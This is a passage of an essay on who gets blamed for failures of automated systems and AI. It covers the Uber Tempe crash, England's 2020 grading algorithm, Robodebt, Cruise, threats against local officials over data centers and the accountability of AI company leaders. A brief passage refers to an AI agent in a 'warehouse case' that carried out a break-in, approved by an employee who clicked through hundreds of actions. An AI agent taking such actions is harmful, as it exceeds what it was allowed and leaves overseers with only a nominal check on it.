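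That happened after the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road, and within days news sites were looping the video of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, glancing down. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a preliminary report on the software, which had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's setup also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

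In its final report in November 2019, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of safety drivers, its failure to guard against their inattention, and Arizona's limited oversight. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

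The driver faced criminal charges, but the company did not. In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been listening to a television show on her phone, not watching it, and had been looking at a device she used for work. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and in December 2020 the company agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

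Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she was not purely a crumple zone. But Uber's managers had chosen the software settings and the one-person crew, and had created a job that required someone to stay alert for hours beside a machine that rarely needed help. They had more control than she did and probably knew more about the risk, since research on pilots had long shown that people do this badly. Google had already moved away from designs that relied on a person to take over. Yet prosecutors charged none of the managers, perhaps partly because each had made only part of the decision, whereas the driver was alone in the car.

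Companies that use AI agents could create the same role in an office. Suppose the wholesaler in the warehouse case had kept requiring a person to approve each action, and an employee had clicked "approve" four hundred times that day. That employee would have authorized the break-in after spending a second or two on a line of text they couldn't check. Elish sees a similar arrangement in Tesla's 2015 proposal to have drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal.

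### Sideways to a machine or another organization

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Knobe found a similar imbalance between blame and praise. Politicians respond by keeping topics off the agenda, passing the buck or finding a scapegoat. They also give up discretion, even when using it could have won them credit. An automated system that sets people's grades or debts is an effective way to do this, since no official decides any single case.

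*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) divides blame avoidance into three strategies. Agency strategies limit an official's formal responsibility, often by delegating a task to another body. Policy strategies choose a procedure that removes discretion or attracts little criticism. Presentational strategies try to influence public opinion through spin, excuses and justifications. Officials have to arrange the delegation or the procedure before anything goes wrong, so once a scandal breaks they rely mostly on presentation. According to an LSE review of Hood's later book *The Blame Game*, Hood thinks officials also seek credit, so they are not always avoiding blame.

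All three strategies appeared in the 2020 dispute over school exams in England. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Its algorithm then gave each school a spread of grades based largely on the school's past results and assigned those grades to students in rank order. A brilliant student whose teachers had predicted a top grade could easily lose it if her school had never had one. Times Higher Education reported that the algorithm downgraded more than a quarter of a million results. After several days of protest, the government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' predictions.

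The government could already point to delegation, because Ofqual is formally independent of ministers, and to procedure, because a formula had marked the students down. The remaining way to shift blame was presentation, or how ministers described the failure. ITV News' *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020) reports that Johnson, then prime minister, at first called the grades "robust" and "dependable". On August 26, after the government had changed course, he told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. BBC's *A-levels and GCSEs* also reports the remark.

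The word "mutant" is misleading because the software applied a fixed formula that Ofqual had designed and tested. Unlike Matthias's elevator, it did not learn in use or turn into something its makers never intended. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual that spring to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, and the formula did this. The Institute for Government's *Gavin Williamson should go too* criticizes the "overwhelming emphasis" in Ofqual's remit on preserving the integrity of results. The unfairness to individual students resulted largely from an aim that people had chosen.

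Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on August 25. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because Johnson had "concluded that there is a need for fresh official leadership". Williamson stayed and denied forcing Collier out, saying the decision was between her and the board of Ofqual, a non-ministerial department (The Journal, 2020). The Institute for Government, on whose board Slater sat, argued that responsibility did not end with officials. It said they might have been right to go if they had given bad advice, but that nobody outside knew what they had advised or what Williamson had asked.

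Hood and colleagues had studied two earlier exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, thousands of results were missing or wrong. In England in 2002, exam boards were accused of moving grade boundaries too far. The table gives times in days from the release of results.

| Failure | Exam officials | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2000 | The exam body's chief executive resigned on day 3. A new minister sacked its board on day 87. | One minister apologized and stayed. The education minister moved to another post on day 82. |
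| England, 2002 | The minister sacked the head of the regulator on day 45. The head of the exam board most at fault stayed. | The education secretary resigned on day 71. |
| England, 2020 | The chief regulator resigned on day 13. The prime minister removed the department's top civil servant a day later. | The education secretary stayed until a reshuffle in September 2021. |

In 2002 the minister could not legally sack the head of the exam board, which was not formally a public body. Delegation can therefore protect the organization that takes on a task as well as the minister who hands it over.

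Hood and colleagues also tested whether the ministers' responses reduced the blame. They scored the blame in six newspapers over about 100 days and checked whether the score changed the day after each main response. In Scotland, none of eleven responses made a detectable difference. In England, seven of twelve did. Blame fell after five of them, four of which included an apology or some remedy, and rose after the other two, which were attempts at instant rebuttal. Sacking the regulator had no detectable effect, and neither did the minister's resignation. However, the test covered only the next day's newspapers, and a resignation may matter more over several months.

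In both cases ministers took between two and three weeks to admit the problem and their responsibility for it. The delay may have been a political mistake. In experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found that people think better of political leaders who accept responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflect it. Perhaps officials deflect anyway because they could lose their jobs or be sued if they admit responsibility.

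### Robodebt and the six referrals

Australia's Robodebt scheme used cruder automation than England's grading algorithm and did more damage. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), which also links it to suicides. The scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records, and it often averaged that income over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported nothing. They then had to prove they did not owe the money. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

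The averaging replaced checks that staff had once made, so no individual official had to decide that a particular person owed money. One department was also responsible for running the scheme and another for social security policy, so each could point to the other's responsibility when the scheme's legality came into question.

In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of its report. One was Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the Robodebt scheme began and later became prime minister. The others were senior officials. SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the NACC at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. SBS News also reported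 that the NACC's inspector then found that its head, Paul Brereton, had engaged in misconduct by not adequately recusing himself despite ties to one of the six. Brereton called it a mistake that the commission would put right, and an investigation began in April 2025.

The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, during work on the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, during the Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

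These findings are not criminal convictions, and the NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors. Both had given evidence to its investigation, but key admissions and statements made there are not admissible in criminal proceedings. The NACC judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The powers that help an inquiry find out what happened can therefore make it harder to punish anyone. The welfare agency had emptied one woman's bank account of A$11,500 without warning, and she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

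Morrison's case resembles that of the chief executive whose manager hid the safety memo. The NACC said he failed to realize that the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. But the royal commission had criticized him for not making an obvious inquiry about whether the scheme was legal, which he rejected. Failing to ask is closer to negligence than to corruption, and the NACC only had to decide whether there had been corruption.

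Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more than findings against individuals. The NACC recommended no further changes because the government had already carried out the royal commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. In this case, these reforms came before the NACC's findings about individuals.

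### Up to a leader who then leaves

In 1964 the sociologists William Gamson and Norman Scotch argued that a baseball team that fires its manager in mid-season is often engaging in ritual scapegoating. They called the firing a "convenient, anxiety-reducing act" that the participants regard as a way to improve performance, even if it improves nothing (quoted in Van Ours 2026, *Dust in the Wind*). On this view, the results depend on the players, and the owner fires the manager to appease the fans. Some organizations may even create a post partly so that its holder can take the blame.

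*Should the Manager be Fired?*, from the Society for American Baseball Research, counts 118 teams that changed managers in mid-season between 1901 and 1975, of which 78 improved and 39 declined. The improvement may not be due to the firings, because owners fire managers after bad runs, and bad runs tend to end on their own.

Van Ours allowed for this in a study of seven seasons of top-level Dutch football, in which clubs replaced 31 managers mid-season. He compared each replacement with a time when the same club had disappointed about as much in another season but kept its manager. Clubs improved by 0.21 points per match after replacing the manager and by 0.38 after keeping him, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few replacements, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Paine argues in *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All* that baseball teams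 may improve more under a new manager than natural recovery would predict.

The evidence from companies is similar. Van Ours cites a meta-analysis by Hilger and colleagues of 91 studies of dismissed top executives, published between 1960 and 2010, which found that changing the leader had no statistically significant effect. Leaders can still matter, since research on German football finds that the best managers win considerably more points than the worst. The result may only mean that boards can't reliably find a better leader at short notice.

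Firing someone can also be a sensible gamble. In van Ours's simple model, a manager's ability lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and a club earns nothing if its manager's ability is below some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the club knows that its current manager is at 0.55. A new manager drawn at random would be worse on average, at 0.5, but would have a 40% chance of meeting the minimum, while the current one has none.

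Investors react to a chief executive's successor as well as to the departure. In *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) studied companies that replaced their chief executive after financial wrongdoing. Investors reacted positively (3.85%) when the company appointed an outsider, and worst when it named an interim chief or no successor. Companies could succeed either by scapegoating the old leader or by signaling change, and did less well if they committed to neither.

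Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021) later separated failures of competence from failures of integrity. Investors welcomed outside successors after either kind of failure. They also welcomed interim chiefs and disliked promoted insiders after a failure of integrity, but were indifferent to both groups after a failure of competence. The finding on interim chiefs is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which also concerned misconduct. Fortune (2023) describes related research in which investors punished companies whose actions contradicted their explanations. For example, the share price tends to fall if a company attributes an accounting problem to a digital transition and its board fires the finance chief a few weeks later.

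A rising share price is evidence that investors expect to make money, which they may do whether or not the company becomes safer. If scapegoating can please investors as much as real change does, a board has little financial reason to prefer real change. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) also challenges the common assumption that a board that forces out a failing chief executive has been monitoring the company well.

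### What changed at Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had not shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. Two days after the suspension, it halted its driverless cars across the country. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, told staff that he took responsibility for the company's situation, and he resigned on November 19.

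Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise had planned to show officials the video without describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody made sure the officials understood what had happened. The firm did not find that employees had intended to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In that case, prosecutors charged the company but no individuals.

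Going by the law firm's account, Vogt was not clearly a scapegoat, because a chief executive has a good deal of control over how a company treats its regulators and whether employees speak up. His departure may also have been the kind of gamble van Ours describes, because a robotaxi company earns nothing without permits, and a new leader might have had a better chance of getting them back.

Whether a dismissal signals reform or replaces it depends on what else the organization changes, particularly whatever led to the failure. Cruise changed a fair amount. It recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, dismissed nine more executives, appointed a chief safety officer and returned to the road in Phoenix with human drivers. It also laid off about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, most of whom presumably had no role in its dealings with regulators. Two insiders ran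 the company until June 2024, when Marc Whitten joined from outside as chief executive.

The part played by GM, Cruise's owner, is harder to judge. In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, which gave Cruise a strong reason to expand quickly. GM's chief executive kept her job. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition. The robotaxi service closed before another serious accident could show whether Cruise had become more honest with regulators.

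## Local officials and the anger over data centers

Councillors in small American towns can't pass blame to a regulator or an algorithm as easily as a minister often can, because their votes are public and their neighbors know where they live. Many of these votes now concern data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, cites a Gallup poll released in May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area. Only 8% of opponents live near one, so most can't be reacting to noise next door.

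### What a town decides

A data center needs a large site, and local rules often reserve such land for farming, so the developer asks the town or county to rezone it. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, says that in practice only local governments have the power to refuse a data center. She adds in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that they assess one the way they would a Walmart. Local governments also negotiate what the community gets in return, since there are no comprehensive federal rules on what developers owe it. According to Spotlight PA (2026), the money could be transformative for many of these towns.

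| Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a site may hold a data center, and on what conditions | Town or county |
| Local tax incentives | Town or county, within state law |
| Water supply | The local water utility, which the town may own |
| Whether to sign a confidentiality agreement | Local officials and the developer |
| Electricity rates | The utility and state regulators, unless the town owns the utility |
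| How much computing power to build nationally | AI companies, their customers and investors |
| Supply of chips | Chipmakers, within export rules |
| How people use AI | Developers, deployers and users, within the law |

Even the first row has exceptions. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration approved a data center on public land within Boulder City, Nevada, without giving residents a say (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*).

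The forces in the lower rows are far larger than any town. Osmonbekov reports that the main Texas grid operator faced requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the state's record peak demand. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Yet *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) describes residents bringing their anger over power bills and lost jobs to township meetings. Township supervisors can do little about either, but they attend these meetings, unlike the people who set electricity rates and train AI models.

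### Judging a vote to rezone

Suppose a seven-member council votes five to two to rezone 500 acres of farmland for a data center. Any of the five could say the motion would have passed without their vote. Under Thompson's looser standard of causation, that does not excuse them, because each vote would have been necessary if the others had not been enough. The five therefore share responsibility for putting a data center on that land, and for the predictable noise and loss of farmland.

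Local officials have less control over power bills. If a town refuses a data center and the developer builds in the next county but buys from the same utility, residents' bills may rise just as much, and the town gets none of the tax revenue. Officials have almost no control over whether AI replaces somebody's job.

Secrecy complicates the question of what councillors knew. In Aruba Today's *U.S. mayors push back against data center boom as AI backlash grows*, Kate Gallego, the mayor of Phoenix, says that because of confidentiality agreements she often learns of a tech company's arrival only from the utility's list of its biggest customers. Officials can therefore know as little as residents, which is a decent excuse for a councillor who asked the right questions and got misleading answers, but a poor one for a councillor who never asked how much water the site would use. Officials who sign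 a confidentiality agreement, by contrast, know things that residents don't but have given up the freedom to explain their votes fully, and explaining votes is a large part of accountability.

Duty is the hardest of the three conditions to apply. Councillors owe residents a careful decision, but people have argued for centuries about whether representatives should follow their voters or their own judgement. Zoning law also narrows the duty, because a US council generally has to base a zoning decision on the effects of the proposed land use. A member who votes no because AI is dangerous may therefore help the developer win in court.

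A councillor might study a proposed data center, tell residents what they need to know, win enforceable limits on noise and water, and then vote yes. That vote may be a mistake, but it is hard to see what the councillor should be blamed for. Voters may still remove the councillor. An election holds officials to account without anyone having to prove fault, and losing one is not a punishment in the way a fine is.

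### Blamed for a project they had rejected

The board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning more than 500 acres of farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt data center that Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI. The developers sued, and the township agreed to a settlement that let construction go ahead, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Residents have been trying to push out their representatives ever since, Gizmodo reports. On May 13, 2026, the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in tears at the end of a two-hour meeting. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said, as quoted in 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*.

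The board chose to settle, and residents can reasonably ask whether it should have fought on. But a township that loses such a case may end up with the data center anyway, along with legal bills and none of the terms it could have negotiated. The board had much less control than the developer, which picked the site and sued, or than the two companies that wanted the computing power, yet board members have to face the residents of Saline at a monthly meeting and those two companies do not.

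### The shooting in Indianapolis

On April 1, 2026, the Metropolitan Development Commission in Indianapolis approved a data center that Metrobloks planned to build, according to ABC News (2026). The site is in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood, part of which Ron Gibson represents on the City-County Council. He had publicly supported the project despite opposition from constituents. At about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, gunfire woke him and his eight-year-old son. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Gibson said somebody had fired 13 rounds at the house and left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt.

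Some reports, including one in the Miami Herald (2026), say that Gibson voted for the data center. Fox News (2026) also refers to his vote, but in the statement it quotes, he supports "the Commission's decision". The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home* says only that he spoke in favor of the project. Gibson openly used his influence, but it was the commission that approved the rezoning. The error is small, but it illustrates how people attribute a little-known body's decision to the one politician whose name they recognize.

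Police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident, and the FBI joined the investigation. The note suggests a motive, though police have not publicly confirmed one. No arrest or charge has been reported, and Gadget Review's undated article *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics* describes the case as unsolved, with no suspects.

Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that Gibson stood by his support for the project. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood group formed to oppose it, condemned the violence. But when a reporter for Heatmap, an energy news site, posted about the shooting, one of the replies that drew the most attention was "make officials scared again".

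### How common the threats are

The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers in the year to April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The article covers the attack on Sam Altman's home four days after the Indianapolis shooting. The group recorded 550 events against local officials across all causes in 2025. Its May 2026 update to the *Threats and Harassment Dataset* recorded 15 events for March, fewer than in February, and most had an unknown or unclassified motive.

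By these numbers, AI and data centers accounted for about one case in a hundred. The true share is probably higher, because some of the unclassified threats may have been about data centers and the count of six was made before a bad summer.

Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* describes several cases from August. On August 3, the council of Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year halt on new data centers. Nine days later, police contacted the mayor about a death threat against council members. Nobody knows whether the sender supports or opposes data centers. In Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people, threats began in May after the town annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site that Google is evaluating. In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who approved a project said he had police stationed outside his house.

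*Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (Inside Towers, 2026) describes earlier cases. A county councillor in Indiana said that someone had made a hoax emergency call to send police to her family's home while she was at a data center meeting. In January 2026, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident accused of threatening to shoot city officials or contractors.

The Soufan Center (2026), a nonprofit that studies extremism, found that online threats over data centers surged from April 2026, but few targeted particular individuals. Its earlier briefing (2026) noted that some of the most threatening language came up around local decisions. The Miami Herald cites a West Point study that found grievances shifting from executives to local officials. That would make sense, because township treasurers, unlike chief executives, usually can't hire guards.

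The Marshall and Saline cases also suggest that threats are useless as a form of accountability. If officials receive threats whether they reject or approve a data center, the threats make the job worse without giving anyone a reason to vote either way.

### Party labels and job titles

In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo used an experiment to study how people choose whom to blame when a disaster involves many officials. They asked participants to rank seven public officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. They gave randomly chosen groups of participants different information about the officials, such as their party or job.

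When participants saw party labels, they put more blame on officials of the opposite party. When they learned what the officials' jobs were, their blame followed the officials' responsibilities more closely, so knowing officials' jobs can partly correct the partisan distortion.

The experiment is a limited guide to data centers. Participants had to rank the officials by blame, so they could blame one more only by blaming another less. Because the list included only public officials, the results also can't show whether people would sooner blame a company.

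Party labels probably matter less in this dispute. Fortune (2026) describes data centers as one of the rare issues that cut across party lines. In a Fox News poll that Osmonbekov cites, 60% of Republicans opposed them, although President Trump champions them. Residents who can't use party to decide which officials to blame may blame whoever is sitting at the front of the room.

The result for job titles is more hopeful. If it applies to zoning disputes as well as floods, residents who learn that state regulators set electricity rates will probably take their complaints about bills to the regulators. A town could test this cheaply by handing out a one-page list of who decides what before each meeting. Saline is a reason for doubt, since its residents could easily have learned that their board had voted no.

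### Voters and decisions that were the council's own

A simpler account of the anger is that voters are holding officials responsible for their own actions. Researchers who transcribed videos of local government meetings found that residents were systematically less supportive of data centers than officials discussing the same proposals. Elections exist to settle such disagreements between representatives and the people they represent. One voter quoted in OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) supported the Wisconsin candidate Francesca Hong because "she's actually listening to what people want".

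In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out the council members who were up for reelection after the council approved a data center. That spring, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a referendum requiring the city to get their approval before it grants large tax incentives. In Imperial County, California, residents began efforts to recall the chair of the county board and to ban data centers by ballot initiative, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026). Resilience reports that towns in six states have put questions about data centers on local ballots.

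In April the Black Church Coalition warned that Gibson and other councillors who seemed to go against their constituents' wishes could expect opposition at election time. By December opponents were campaigning against them, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

This account explains most of the elections fairly well. A councillor who approves a site has made a choice and is responsible for it, even if AI companies created the demand. But the account doesn't explain the treatment of Saline's board, and it explains little about people who live nowhere near a data center. The Port Washington vote seems the best targeted of these responses, because it changed who makes the decision and didn't require finding someone to blame. Removing a council is a cruder remedy, since the new members may be unable to undo a rezoning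 their predecessors granted.

### Moratoriums proposed and adopted

A moratorium is a temporary halt on new projects, usually to give a government time to write rules. Two published counts seem to conflict because they measure different things, and neither is a count of moratoriums in force. Osmonbekov counts more than 120 moratoriums that local officials had proposed, in 38 states, as of July 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 500 towns restrict building. The larger figure presumably includes other restrictions, such as permanent zoning limits, because it far exceeds the number of moratoriums proposed.

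The difference matters because many proposals fail. Marshall adopted its moratorium, but the Salix council voted 3–2 against one on August 20. Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to block it, according to Fortune (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium bill in the spring, but New York's became the nation's first statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in July, according to Salo (2026) in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*.

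### What the opposition has stopped

According to the tracking group Data Center Watch, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that this was the most in any three months since the group began tracking in 2023. The total includes delayed projects, so it overstates how much construction the opposition has permanently prevented.

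A developer that loses in one county can also try another. In August, OpenAI agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in southern Ohio, and the executive overseeing its computing told Time that "we should have bought a lot more". Local refusals clearly affect where companies build, but it is harder to tell how they affect the total amount built, though delays on this scale must have some effect.

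Some developers have responded with lawsuits. Besides the Saline lawsuit, developers sued Chatham County, North Carolina, and in August 2026 DC Blox asked a federal court to overturn a zoning moratorium in Nashville, according to Heatmap. A small government that expects to be sued may approve a project it would otherwise refuse, and then take the blame.

States have intervened on both sides. West Virginia passed a bill in 2025 that reduces local zoning powers over data centers, while New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar one in May 2026. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to scrutinize data centers before they connect to the grid. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order on August 18 that set new requirements on energy costs and the environment and removed AI data centers from a fast-track permit program. Governors have some power over electricity costs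 and grid connections, which town councils mostly lack. If anger at local meetings helped push governors to act, it eventually reached people who could address the complaint, though local officials faced much of it first.

### Negotiating in public

Hostility seems to make officials less willing to appear in public. The Bridging Divides Initiative regularly surveys about 400 local elected officials and 200 school board members. In the third quarter of 2025, more elected officials than before said that hostility had made them less willing to take part in political and civic activities (*BDI Analysis*). Hiller (2026), presenting the group's research to mayors, quotes an official who "really was afraid to go to those meetings". The surveys cover hostility over every issue and rely on what officials say about themselves, so they can't show how much data centers contribute.

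Some councils have restricted public comment, and police have arrested opponents at meetings. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports at least 37 arrests of data center opponents in 2026, many for breaking minor rules. One of those arrested was a farmer in Oklahoma who had spoken for a few seconds too long. Arrests like that are likely to convince residents that the council has something to hide.

Ordinary political pressure has sometimes had the opposite effect. The councils of Chandler and Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected large projects amid anger over confidentiality agreements, according to Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide*. After residents of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, protested the annexation of 827 acres, the city's leaders promised answers before any vote to rezone the land (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

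Public anger can strengthen a town's bargaining position. Officials who can truthfully tell a developer that voters will reject a bad deal have good reason to demand a better one, and Port Washington's referendum lets its officials make that argument whenever a developer wants a large tax incentive. But fear of facing residents at a public meeting gives officials a strong reason to settle the terms privately before residents hear about the project. Such secrecy is part of what angered residents in Chandler and Tucson.

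## AI chief executives as targets of public anger

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a say in how the company trains its models, unlike township supervisors. People therefore have a better reason to be angry with the leaders of AI companies than with most of the officials they shout at in town halls. How much better depends on what those leaders can decide, which varies by company.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

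Mark Zuckerberg has the safest job of the four leaders below because Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote him. His shares carry ten votes each, which gives him roughly 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the stock.

| Company | Leader | Who can remove the leader | Leader's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, whose members he can replace | A majority |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Its parent company, Alphabet | No control; Alphabet's two founders hold about half its votes |
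| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The company's board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints | No controlling stake |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of which an independent trust has the right to elect | No majority |

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the events. According to the company's summary, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

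Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 showed that the staff and Microsoft, who wanted him back, could together overrule the board. Many employees also had shares to sell, which would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed. Altman does not control the company himself. Unlike Zuckerberg, he had no block of votes to save him if they had wanted him gone. The staff and Microsoft therefore bear some responsibility for leaving him in charge. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires a forum that can impose consequences, and the board, which was that forum, was overruled.

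Anthropic's trust has never faced such a fight. Its members have no financial stake in the company, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the members' consent.

### What rivals and governments leave to choice

AI executives often argue that if they slowed down, somebody less careful would overtake them. The competition is real, and the industry would carry on if one chief executive stopped work. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April 2026 that the market was "as competitive as I have ever seen it", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

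But companies under the same pressure have made different decisions. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts in February 2026 for refusing to lift restrictions that kept its model from being used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On the same day, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract, saying that its tools would not be used for domestic surveillance. Each company made its own decision, even though the government could make refusal expensive.

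Competition is an even weaker excuse for lobbying, since a rule that binds every developer slows a company's rivals too. Platformer reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed, and lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also says OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield the company from liability for serious harm, provided it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. A company can have good reasons to oppose a badly drafted bill, but executives who say the race leaves them no choice should be able to name a rule for slowing it that they would accept.

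Governments may also put pressure on executives personally. In November 2026 President Trump claimed that his team had been preparing to arrest the head of a top AI lab. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head of a Top AI Lab*, cautions that the claim may not be true. Radar Digital's *Trump reports arrest threat to AI company executive* (2026) reports that the executive supposedly changed course after the warning, though Trump did not name the executive or the alleged offence. If the story is true, an official influenced a company by privately threatening its leader, and outsiders cannot judge whether the leader had done anything wrong.

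Chief executives can fairly take much of the blame for a hurried release, an under-resourced safety team or a cynical lobbying campaign. They deserve much less blame for the existence of the AI race, although founders who helped start it deserve more than executives hired later.

### Making a public figure

The leaders of AI companies have warned the public for years about the dangers of their work. In 2014 Elon Musk said, "We are summoning the demon." Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer, which collects these remarks, also cites a 2025 remark in which Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project.

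AI executives have also made large claims about work. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, recalls Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Angelo notes that such predictions may help justify the companies' valuations. They have not made AI popular with US voters, 26% of whom viewed it positively and 46% negatively in an NBC News poll from early 2026.

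These statements matter for blame because they are evidence of what executives knew. Someone who has publicly described AI as a threat to human existence can't later claim not to have known it was dangerous. But a general warning doesn't prove that the executive knew about a particular flaw in a particular system, and a sincere warning counts in a leader's favor if the leader acts on it. It is hard for these executives to explain why they keep building AI while warning that it could cause a catastrophe. They usually answer that others would build it anyway and do it worse, so the argument for letting them continue depends partly on their own judgement and honesty.

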